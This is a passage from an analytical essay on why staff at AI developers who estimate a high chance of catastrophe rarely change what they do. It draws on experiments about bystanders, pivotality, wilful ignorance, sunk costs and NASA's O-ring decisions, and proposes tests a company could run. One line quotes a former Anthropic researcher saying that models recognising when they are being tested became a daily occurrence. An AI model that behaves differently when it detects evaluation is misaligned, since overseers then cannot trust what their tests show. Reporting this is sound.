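| Satellite security | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The system made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but support rose much more for satellite security. For science funding, the 0.10 difference in support could easily be due to chance. Even the top of its margin of error, 0.24, is less than a third of the rise in closeness. An issue can therefore start to feel much closer without people wanting much more done about it.

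Ashkinaze and colleagues also estimated how much of the change in support came from closeness. For science funding, they estimated that closeness raised support by 0.33 compared with unrelated writing, more than three times the total change. For that to be right, something else about the exercise must have lowered support by 0.23. More likely, the estimate is too high because people who already favour science funding also tend to find it relevant to their lives, so the two ratings go together whether or not one causes the other. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't establish cause, since they did not assign closeness at random.

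For satellites, closeness accounted for less than half of the gain over the expert's story. Participants may also have learned more about the size of the risk. When the researchers asked what had worked, about a third of the substantive answers described discovering how much everyday life depends on satellites. One participant realised that "a lot of what I use works on these systems". Learning this would give people a reason to support action even if the risk felt no closer.

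The researchers favor the explanation that people had more settled opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. Among participants who said they knew little about science funding, support rose by 0.32 compared with readers of the expert's story, while it hardly changed among the rest. The experiments also measured support differently, though, with two questions in the first and seven in the second.

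Staff at AI developers know far more about AI risk than these participants knew about satellites, and many have argued about it for years, so the science-funding result is probably the better guide to how they would respond. An employee who has read every argument for a 20 percent estimate may still never have imagined what a catastrophe would do to her own life. Imagining it could make the catastrophe feel closer without changing her views about what the company should do.

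People also tend to disbelieve catastrophic scenarios. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility was the most common complaint in that experiment. Others said they became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. People would find an AI catastrophe harder to believe than a failed card payment, and would much more easily treat it as a purely personal emergency.

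Neither experiment was about AI risk, and the researchers did not observe anyone's behavior. The closest they came was asking people whether they intended to vote against a politician who would cut satellite security. Participants answered minutes after writing the story, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

### What climate research adds

Climate change offers a longer record, because campaigners have spent years trying to make it feel local and immediate. In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012), Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon analysed a survey of 1,822 people in Britain. Those who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious harm in developing countries were also more prepared to save energy, so distance evidently did not stop them from caring.

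A survey can't show that closeness caused the concern, because someone who already worries about the climate is more likely to connect a local flood with it. Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed later work in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023). They found that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them, and that making it seem closer does not reliably lead them to do more. Ashkinaze and colleagues likewise say that earlier attempts to reduce distance had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour.

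People who have lived through extreme weather tend to believe more strongly in climate change. But people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more already believe in the danger, so the climate findings are more useful here as a warning that most people can regard a danger as real, close and present while changing little in what they do. Cost, habit and doubt about whether one person can make a difference remain even when the danger no longer seems distant.

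### Checking for distance at a developer

A company can look for an effect of distance in answers it may already have, by comparing employees who give similar conditional estimates but expect a catastrophe at different times, some within three years and others after twenty. If distance makes people less likely to act, those who expect a catastrophe sooner should be more likely to have changed a project, a schedule or a job. However, someone who expects a catastrophe very soon may also think it is too late to prevent. To help separate the two effects, the company could also ask how much each option would lower the risk.

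An experiment could test whether managers fail to act because the cost of acting is close, rather than because the catastrophe is distant. A random half of managers would say whether they support a three-month delay to a launch planned for next month. The others would answer the same question about a launch planned for next year, with the same stated cost and reduction in risk. If support is clearly higher for the later launch, making the catastrophe more vivid is probably the wrong remedy. The company should instead ask for the decision earlier, while managers still find the delay easy to accept.

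## Testing for shared responsibility

A manager who would accept a delay may still wait for someone else to propose it. Suppose an employee and forty colleagues all see a worrying test result a week before a launch. She may not feel responsible for raising it, since any of the others could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Or she may notice that the others look calm and conclude that the result is harmless. Or she may be worried and feel responsible, but expect the launch to go ahead whatever she does, which would put her pivotality close to zero.

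The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is true, although people often group them all as the "bystander effect". Making it her job to object would help if she had been leaving that to others, but much less if she thought the result was harmless or if management would overrule her anyway.

### A seizure over the intercom

Research on diffusion of responsibility began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had watched without calling the police, but Barleben and O'Mahony write in *Bystander Effect* that it is now unclear whether any neighbour heard her cries and failed to act.

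Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, doubted that such witnesses were indifferent. They put students in separate rooms and asked them to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. One speaker said he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer and choke, and begged for help. Each student was hearing only recordings, but nearly all believed the seizure was real. Only one microphone worked at a time, so students couldn't ask the others what they were doing. They could get help only by leaving their room to find an assistant down the hall.

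| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small, but a gap between 11 of 13 and 4 of 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the fit, while 38 percent of those who thought four others were listening never did.

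The students couldn't see one another, so other people's calm faces can't explain the result. But a student might have felt less obliged to help, or might have assumed that someone else had already gone for help. The second reason concerns pivotality, or whether the student's own action would change the outcome. If each of four other listeners had a 31 percent chance of reporting the fit, the chance that none of them would was 0.69⁴, or about 23 percent. The experiment can't show how much each reason contributed. The students said they had been aware of the other listeners but that it had made no difference. So asking employees whether shared responsibility affects them is unlikely to reveal whether it does.

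Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn over whether to help when the experiment ended. An employee who worries constantly about AI catastrophe but does nothing about it may be in the same state, and frightening her further would not help her decide.

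The victim's own prospects depend on whether anyone reports the fit. If each of *n* listeners has a probability *P* of reporting it, and they act independently, then:

probability that someone reports it = 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ

With the figures in the table, this comes to about 85 percent for one listener, 85 percent for two and 84 percent for five. Each listener was less likely to help in a larger group, which cancelled out the advantage of having more listeners. Help also came later in the largest group. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported the fit, while nobody in that group had.

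### Smoke in the waiting room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley tested what happens when people can see each other. Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began coming through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it within six minutes. When two people secretly working for the researchers sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10 percent of students reported it.

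The researchers also put three real participants in the room together. In three of the eight groups, someone reported the smoke. If each person had been as likely to report it as the students who were alone, someone would have done so in 98 percent of groups.

Most of the students who kept quiet said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam. Each one probably saw the others calmly filling in forms and decided there was no emergency, without realising that his own calm was reassuring them too. They can't have been leaving a stranger to suffer, since any fire would have endangered them as well.

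This could easily happen at an AI developer. The employees who voiced doubts in November were anonymous, so their colleagues may not know how many people share those doubts. But a colleague's calm can also be good evidence. If forty engineers have each studied a test result and found an innocent explanation, a forty-first should worry less. Calm is misleading only when it comes from seeing that others are calm.

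### How well the bystander effect has held up

The bystander effect has appeared repeatedly across studies, unlike several other effects in this field. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent helped when alone, compared with less than 53 percent in groups.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of −0.35, on a scale nearly identical to *d*. An effect of that size would reduce the share of people who help from 75 percent to about 61 percent. The drop in the seizure experiment was about four times as large. The −0.35 could be an overestimate if journals were more likely to publish positive findings, as they were with the identifiable victim effect.

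The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. The Psychologist describes one experiment, also led by Fischer, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 percent of people who were alone went to help, but only 6 percent of those with someone beside them. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and so are more likely to act.

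The size of an AI catastrophe may offer little protection against the bystander effect, because an employee sees only a line in a test log, which is as ambiguous as smoke from a vent. She is more likely to act if people have already agreed on what such a line would mean.

Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker bystander effect among people who knew each other, so coworkers who know one another well may be less prone to it.

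Philpot, Liebst and colleagues later studied bystanders outside the laboratory. Their paper, *Would I be Helped?*, used surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of someone helping by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

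This finding doesn't refute the earlier experiments. The victim usually got help, but most bystanders did nothing. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than four intervened. Philpot and colleagues also counted calming gestures as intervention, and making such a gesture is easier than reporting a problem to a manager who wants to launch.

The evidence on danger is less settled than the laboratory results suggest. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) cites camera research by Marie Lindegaard and colleagues in which people were as likely to intervene in more dangerous incidents as in less dangerous ones. Both findings could be true, because the laboratory studies compared people who were alone with people who had company, while the cameras mostly recorded crowds.

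*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further than either, saying that the presence of other people can make someone more likely to intervene in a violent emergency. Fischer and colleagues more cautiously summarize their own findings as showing that other people's presence did not reduce helping in some dangerous situations. The Floyd case also shows that speaking up may not be enough. Bystanders pleaded with the police officer kneeling on Floyd's neck but couldn't make him stop.

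### When one refusal is not enough

One person's report of a seizure is enough, but one company that holds back in a race may achieve little if its rivals carry on. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) reports the experiment that comes closest to this situation.

The study had 252 participants in Bonn, mostly students. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or receive nothing and let it live. They first watched a video of mice dying this way. The other 128 faced the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Group members chose at the same time, without knowing what the others chose. Anyone who accepted the money kept it, but if even one person accepted, all eight mice died. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without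 the experiment.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 percent accepted the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups (*p* = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if groups made no difference). The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 percentage points. The difference in outcomes was much larger, with more than half the mice surviving when people decided alone and none surviving in the groups.

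Falk and colleagues also asked people in groups how likely it was that all seven others had refused, the only case in which their own refusal would save the mice. People who gave lower estimates were more likely to have accepted the money (a rank correlation of −0.54, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none).

### Why people accept what they would refuse alone

The researchers' model shows how low pivotality could produce this result. Let *c* be a person's moral cost, meaning how much she minds the mice dying, measured in units of the €10 payment. Let *p* be her pivotality. If she accepts, she gains 1 and the mice certainly die, so the result is worth 1 − *c* to her. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so refusing is worth −(1 − *p*) × *c*. She does at least as well by accepting when:

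1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*) × *c*

which simplifies to

*c* ≤ 1 / *p*

Suppose her moral cost is 5, meaning she would need €50 to let the mice die by her own decision. Alone, her pivotality is 1, and she refuses because 5 is greater than 1. In a group, she cares about the mice just as much, but she accepts once she thinks her pivotality is 0.2 or less, because 1/0.2 is 5.

The rule is a version of the earlier formula for the value of an action. Refusing lowers the probability of the loss by *p* and costs €10.

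Each person who accepts also lowers everyone else's pivotality. Suppose 10 percent of people have a moral cost of 1 or less and would accept even alone. Once people take this into account, each person's pivotality, the chance that the seven others all refuse, falls to 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. Anyone with a moral cost up to 2.1 now accepts too, which lowers pivotality again. The table continues the process with invented figures for how many people have each moral cost.

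| Share expected to refuse | Chance that all seven others refuse | Highest moral cost at which people accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 48% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 21% | 4.8 |
| 65% | 5% | 20 |
| 25% | 0.006% | about 16,000 |

By the last row, only people who have a very high moral cost or refuse on principle still refuse. Yet 90 percent of the population would have refused if they were deciding alone, and all of them would prefer that everyone in the group refuse. The process only starts if a few people don't mind the harm, or if others at least suspect that such people exist. If everyone had a moral cost above 1 and trusted that everyone else did too, they could all refuse.

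Falk and colleagues estimated that the average moral cost of killing eight mice was about 7.1 times the payment, and that only 9 percent of people would have accepted if each had decided alone whether to kill all eight. By these estimates, the group outcome was as bad for the average participant as losing €65. These figures are rougher than the difference in acceptance rates because they depend on assumptions about how moral costs vary between people.

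By the same estimates, about 14 percent of people would refuse whatever the others did. Among participants who were certain that refusing would change nothing, 18 percent still refused. They gave up €10 without affecting what happened to the mice, but refusing would have looked more worthwhile to others if they had known they could rely on such people.

### Whether pivotality is the real cause

The correlation doesn't prove that low pivotality made people accept the money. Participants stated their beliefs just after choosing, so those who took the money may have told themselves that the mice would die anyway. People who care little about mice may also assume that others feel the same.

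A second experiment helps with both problems. Participants could keep €10 or have the researchers give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if nobody kept the money. Of the participants who decided alone, 39.7 percent kept it, compared with 58.3 percent in groups (*p* = 0.004). This confirms the main result, though with the same research team and a similar pool of students. Observers who took no part in the choice earned €2 if they estimated pivotality accurately. Their average estimate was about the same as the participants', so self-serving excuses are unlikely to explain the participants' beliefs as a whole.

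In another version, the eight people chose in turn and could see whether anyone had already kept the money. Once someone had, about 95 percent of those who followed kept it too. While the donation was still intact, about 32 percent kept the money, no more than among people deciding alone. Being in a group evidently did not make people more selfish when their choice could still matter. Seeing someone else keep the money may also have made doing so feel more acceptable, but the simplest explanation for so large a difference is that later choices could no longer save the donation.

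Participants greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. Given how many people kept the money, the chance that all seven others would refuse it was about 0.2 percent. When the groups that chose simultaneously learned that someone had destroyed the donation and played again, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, but it hardly changed among people deciding alone. Some of the restraint in the first round therefore depended on people overestimating their influence. A company that accurately tells its staff how little influence each of them has could make them less willing to object, unless it also gives them more influence.

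### Rival developers

The argument that someone else will do it anyway is common outside the laboratory. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, who defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016 by saying that if Britain stopped, other Western countries would quickly take its place. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as reasoning much the same way about their rivals.

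Suppose a catastrophe can be avoided only if every developer holds back, and each company thinks each rival has a 70 percent chance of holding back. With three developers, a company's pivotality is 0.7², or 49 percent, and it will hold back if avoiding the catastrophe matters to it more than about twice as much as racing. With eight, its pivotality is 8 percent, and avoiding the catastrophe has to matter more than 12 times as much. Restraint therefore becomes harder as companies join the race, even if the newcomers are no more reckless than the others. A single developer whose leaders think the danger is imaginary can start the same unravelling that people with low moral costs start in the table.

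The match is imperfect, mainly because AI risk comes in degrees. After one person had taken the money, the other seven could do no further harm. A fifth developer that joins four others may still raise the risk, for instance from 18 percent to 20. By stopping, it could then lower the risk by two percentage points, even if the others never stop. A company that says the race will continue without it has shown only that it can't remove the risk entirely, and it still has to estimate how much risk it adds.

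Developers can also talk to each other and watch each other's launches, although Benton has warned that agreeing on restraint exposes them to antitrust law. The students who chose simultaneously couldn't promise to refuse if the others did. An agreement that takes effect only when every major developer has signed would give each of them a pivotality of 1, if the others were ready to sign and outsiders could check that they complied. Without a way to check, a company might sign and carry on in secret. The experiment in which people chose in turn suggests that one visible breach could end everyone else's restraint.

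A student who took the money lost nothing when the mice died, but a catastrophe would kill AI developers' own staff and shareholders. Companies therefore have a selfish reason for restraint that the students lacked, though it weakens as much as the moral reasons do when one company's choice is unlikely to change the outcome. The students also knew exactly what taking the money would do, whereas developers disagree about whether racing will cause a catastrophe at all. Some developers may therefore be doing what they would do even if the decision were theirs alone.

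### Teams within one developer

Inside a company, the problem depends on how many people have to object to stop a project. If several engineers could each train a dangerous model, one refusal changes little, as in the choice about the mice, so people argue about whether being replaceable justifies staying in a job. When any one team can stop a launch, the danger is that each will leave the objecting to the others.

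Suppose five teams review a model, and any team working alone would catch a certain flaw 80 percent of the time. If all five worked that hard and independently, at least one would catch it more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if each team relies on the other four and its own chance drops to 30 percent, the chance that at least one catches the flaw is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, which is only slightly better than the 80 percent chance with one team working alone.

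*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that naming a safety lead helped teams of AI agents, most reliably when they also had a written safety specification. However, the study tested Claude models, not people.

A developer could run drills to find out which mechanism affects its own staff. It would tell everyone in advance that it sometimes plants false warnings in test results, as many companies do with fake phishing emails. It would then send randomly chosen employees the same planted warning with different notes attached, and count how many reported it within a day.

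- One group would learn that nobody else had received the warning.
- Another would learn that five people had received it, and nothing about what they had done.
- A further group would learn that five people had received it and that none had reported it yet.
- The last group would learn that five people had received it and that two had marked it as harmless.

If reporting falls when people know about the other recipients but recovers when they learn that none of them has reported it, they were probably assuming that someone else had dealt with it. If reporting stays low, they may feel less obliged to act, or they may be taking the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. A further drop in the last group would point to the second explanation, though employees may have good reason to trust the two colleagues. The company would need about 70 people in each group to detect a fall as large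 as the one in the 1981 review, from 75 to 53 percent.

The company could also test whether people are more likely to report the warning when their own report would make a difference. It could tell half of each group that any report would pause the launch for a day, and the other half that a committee would consider reports after the launch. If many more people in the first half reported the warning, the company should change who can pause a launch before it tries to make its staff more worried.

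## Testing for pay, selection and growing used to the risk

Some employees would keep quiet about a warning even if one report could stop the launch, because the launch may decide their bonus or complete two years of their work. Others never minded building a technology they consider dangerous, which is partly why they took the job. Still others have seen so many alarming test results come to nothing that a new one no longer alarms them. Any of these people might feel the danger and picture it clearly, so a more frightening message would probably change little.

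### What Coxon gave up

AI developers pay employees partly in shares, which vest, or become theirs to keep, only after they have stayed for some time. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months. Coxon left after four months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The value of the shares he gave up isn't public. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still has a financial interest in the industry. Mills adds that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and had presumably collected their stock.

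Pay can keep people in a job in two ways. Someone may value the money more than a small reduction in the risk. Or the money may affect what she believes, so that she never notices a conflict. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it is harder to detect because she would sincerely deny it. Status and enjoyment can affect beliefs in the same way. Bengio, for example, admitted that he had believed whatever let him continue the work he loved.

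Coxon described one belief at Anthropic that could have arisen this way. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. He also said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He was worried about this happening in the future, but had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

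### Choosing not to know

The best-known experiment on this kind of reasoning is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006). One participant, the "dictator", chose between two ways of paying herself and an anonymous stranger, who had no say. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) lists the amounts.

| Dictator's choice | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for herself, $1 for the stranger | $6 for herself, $5 for the stranger |
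| B | $5 for herself, $5 for the stranger | $5 for herself, $1 for the stranger |

When dictators knew they were playing version 1, 74 percent gave up a dollar and chose B. Other dictators knew their own payments but not the stranger's, because the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four percent didn't click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found version 1, 25 percent took the $6. These figures imply that about 52 percent of dictators in version 1 would take the $6 when they could avoid knowing the stranger's payment, compared with 26 percent when they couldn't.

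If the dictators had cared only about how much each person received, they would all have clicked. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann's kinder interpretation is that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help.

Later studies have repeatedly found the same behaviour. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 experiments that used this game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, stayed ignorant. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a broader meta-analysis, covered 6,531 people. Forty percent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. If ignorance affected only the people who chose it, about 16 of every 40 who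 avoided the information would have acted altruistically if told the facts.

The rate varied from 16 to 73 percent between the 14 experiments, and some studies elsewhere found no effect. Some participants may not have been paying attention, but that makes it hard to explain why participants readily looked up the information when ignorance would not have excused a selfish choice. All the studies in the larger meta-analysis took place in American or Western European laboratories or online (Medical Xpress, 2023), and none involved a career.

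Most people at an AI developer will hear that AI might kill everyone, but they can easily avoid learning how much their own project adds to the risk. An engineer could freely discuss her overall estimate without ever comparing the risk with and without her project, a comparison that might oblige her to stop working on it.

If that is happening, the company should change how staff receive the information. According to Grossman and Hua, far fewer participants in one experiment stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to look, and fewer still when they were shown the facts unless they declined. Cues meant to evoke empathy had no effect in the studies Grossman and Hua cite.

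### Who thinks the gamble is fair

People can also know all the facts and adopt a convenient view of what is right. In an experiment by James Konow that Spiekermann describes, pairs of participants stuffed the same number of envelopes, but the researchers arbitrarily credited one partner with more money per envelope. That partner then divided the joint earnings and kept 59 percent on average. Afterwards they divided money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing to gain themselves, and 39 percent of those in the analysis still favoured the stranger with the higher rate. People who had never divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally.

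Some participants had apparently persuaded themselves that a higher rate entitled someone to more, and they kept believing it after the belief no longer earned them money. (They may instead have sympathised with the stranger who resembled them.) An employee who sold their shares might therefore keep a belief that the shares had encouraged.

Another experiment, by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, is closer to the complaint that developers are gambling with other people's lives. One participant, the proposer, could split $10 equally with a receiver, keep $8 and give $2, or let a coin toss choose between those two splits. The coin toss was worth an average of $6.50 to the proposer and $3.50 to the receiver. Eighty-one percent of proposers considered it fair, but only 51 percent of receivers did. Proposers had guessed that 76 percent of receivers would.

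A developer could look for the same bias by asking staff to guess what share of Americans want companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, the share was 30 percent. If staff with a lot of unvested equity guessed much lower than new recruits doing similar work, pay would be a likely reason.

### Work already done

A sunk cost is one that a person can't recover. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) tested whether sunk costs make people more willing to do harm. In one story, the participant was developing a drug that required killing 100 more laboratory monkeys, and had just learned that another company was selling a better and cheaper drug. Half of the participants read that they had already killed 900 monkeys, and half that they had not started.

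| Remaining step | What participants rated | Effect of sunk costs (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 100 monkeys | Willingness to continue | 0.68 |
| Cut down 100 pine trees | Willingness to continue | 0.26 |
| Demolish 100 families' homes for a road | Willingness to continue | 0.83 |
| Clear 100 empty plots for a road | Willingness to continue | 0.36 |
| Kill 100 monkeys | Moral acceptability | 0.36 |
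| Demolish 100 families' homes for a road | Moral acceptability | 0.31 |

Past harm made further harm seem more acceptable, even though the further harm would achieve nothing. Sunk costs also appeared to have more influence when continuing was immoral, though only the road story showed this clearly. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people are unwilling to admit their earlier investment was in vain, but warn that monkeys may also have been a larger investment than trees.

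These decisions were imagined, and the researchers excluded about a third of their recruits for failing comprehension questions. The project with sunk costs was also 90 percent complete, so some participants may have wanted to finish it rather than justify past spending. An AI developer's staff would also deny that their work is futile. Still, a team that has spent a year on a model probably shouldn't decide alone whether to stop it after a bad test result.

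Experience differs from a sunk cost because it affects what someone can do next. If ten years in AI have made an engineer unusually good at securing models, that skill is a reason for her to stay.

### How selection could produce the pattern

An AI company can employ many people whose high estimates don't affect what they do, even if such estimates usually do affect what people do. Suppose that 1,000 people have the skills the company needs, and that half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Of these 500, half think nobody should build AI at such odds, and half think the work is still worth doing. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone without an objection joins and stays.

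| Group | Qualified | Joined | Still there after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| High estimate, willing to build AI | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| High estimate, unwilling to build AI | 250 | 50 | 20 |

Of the 500 qualified people with high estimates, 230 turned down the job or left it because of those estimates. The other 270 are employees after three years, and 93 percent of them see no reason to stop. Anyone who surveyed the company would miss the 230 and conclude that estimates hardly affect conduct. This would happen without anyone in the example being numb, confused or dishonest.

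Selection can explain the gap between estimates and actions only if people leave because of how they respond to an estimate, not just because the estimate is high. If worried people left at the same rate whatever they thought their worry required of them, the company would have fewer of them, but those who remained would be as ready to act as before. Such selection may help explain Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned. Long-serving staff could be more worried than newcomers and also more comfortable continuing, because colleagues who were worried and uncomfortable have left.

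Selection can also work in the other direction, when a high estimate leads someone to join a safety team.

### What departures and hiring reveal

Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading developers since 2023. This shows that selection happens, but not that it happens enough to matter, since these companies employ thousands of people. The July letter, whose signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, is evidence that some worried people remain.

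Departures are also hard to interpret one at a time. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* reports that when Sharma left Anthropic in February, two other researchers there, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, had just announced that they were leaving for new ventures. A person might start a company because she dislikes her employer's safety record, or cite safety when she was leaving anyway. Some leavers have also had a financial reason to say nothing. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested equity of leavers who refused to promise not to criticise it, though the company said it had never cancelled any.

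Hiring is probably the larger filter, and outsiders can see even less of it. They don't know how many people decline an offer, or never apply, because of the risk. Developers don't publish applicants' estimates of the risk, or compare the estimates of people who leave with those of people who stay. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the calm inside a company comes from selection.

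### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle program's second flight, although the design allowed for no such damage.

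In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced what happened in between. When engineers found damage, they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle then flew and returned safely. When the next damage was slightly worse, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures, contrary to the popular story that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

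The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later looked at every flight, including those without damage. O-rings were damaged on all four launches with joints below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged launches would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300.

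The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the chance near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The safe flights could not justify the managers' confidence. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number before Challenger, was about 79 percent (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right that 1 flight in 100 would fail, and nearly 100 percent if the managers were right. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56 percent sure of the managers' figure. Years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the risk is low, because someone who puts the risk at 10 percent over ten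 years already gives any single year about a 99 percent chance of passing safely.

NASA's managers had a low estimate and acted accordingly, so they are a poor match for AI researchers who give high ones. NASA's handling of the O-rings in 1985 is a better match. It made them a formal constraint on launching, which meant the problem had to be resolved before the next flight, and then waived the constraint before each later flight. Everyone could read that the danger was serious, but waiving the constraint had become routine.

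### Near misses that look like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this process in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, who included NASA staff, judged a manager who had skipped safety checks on an uncrewed spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that only a lucky alignment with the sun kept a flaw from ruining it, and some that the flaw did ruin it. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and well above the manager whose mission failed, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

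In another experiment, participants drove an imaginary rover across Mars. The forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a 38 percent risk. Among people who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, about three-quarters drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups had read the same probabilities, so this is unusually direct evidence that people can be given a probability and still act on something else.

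Some of the drivers may have been reasoning well. If the 40 percent figure is right, a rover has only a 22 percent chance of surviving three storms, so one that has survived them may be tougher than the forecast assumes. But this reasoning doesn't justify praising the lucky manager, because the people who did so knew that only luck had saved the mission.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found in experiments that people took more risks after a near miss described as a disaster that "did not happen", and more precautions after one described as a disaster that "almost happened". Tinsley and Dillon then worked with Peter Madsen to study American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses without a clear warning sign. Most of this work comes from one group of researchers, though the airline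 records concern real decisions.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed conduct

Going by the airline findings, developers should have learned from the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the danger was obvious and there was a real victim. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, but OpenAI began training a more powerful model the next month. An incident can evidently interrupt work without changing the schedule for long, although Anthropic's later delay to pretraining shows that schedules can change.

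People may be more likely to get used to smaller surprises. Coxon told Mills that models recognising when they are being tested had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Staff may have stopped worrying about this because they learned how to allow for it, which would be reasonable, or simply because it happens every day. A company would need a record of what its staff once said they would do if it happened, and of the evidence that later persuaded them not to do it, to tell which explanation is right.

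### People who stay because they think it helps

Many staff would reject all of these explanations and say they stay because their work lowers the risk. Some are surely right, but pay, status and past effort all encourage people to believe this about themselves, so the fact that many employees believe it is weak evidence that it is true.

Konow's experiment suggests asking people before they have a stake in the answer. A developer could tell recruits who have not yet accepted an offer about an anonymous employee's role, estimate of catastrophe and likely influence, then ask whether that person should stay. If current employees with the same expertise say "stay" far more often than the recruits, their position may be affecting their judgment, though they may also know more about the work.

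Staff who stay to reduce the risk should also want to know how much their projects add to it, since knowing would help them decide where to work. If someone says she stays for safety but avoids that information, her explanation deserves less trust.

### Telling these causes from numbing and shared responsibility

If people fail to act because they feel little about a danger or share responsibility for it, they should act once it becomes vivid or clearly theirs to deal with. The other explanations predict different patterns, and a developer could look for many of them in records it already keeps.

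| Explanation | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Safety objections and resignations before and after shares vest | Many more come just after |
| Chosen ignorance | Risk summaries that staff must click to open, and ones that open automatically | Many don't click, and more people object when the summary opens automatically |
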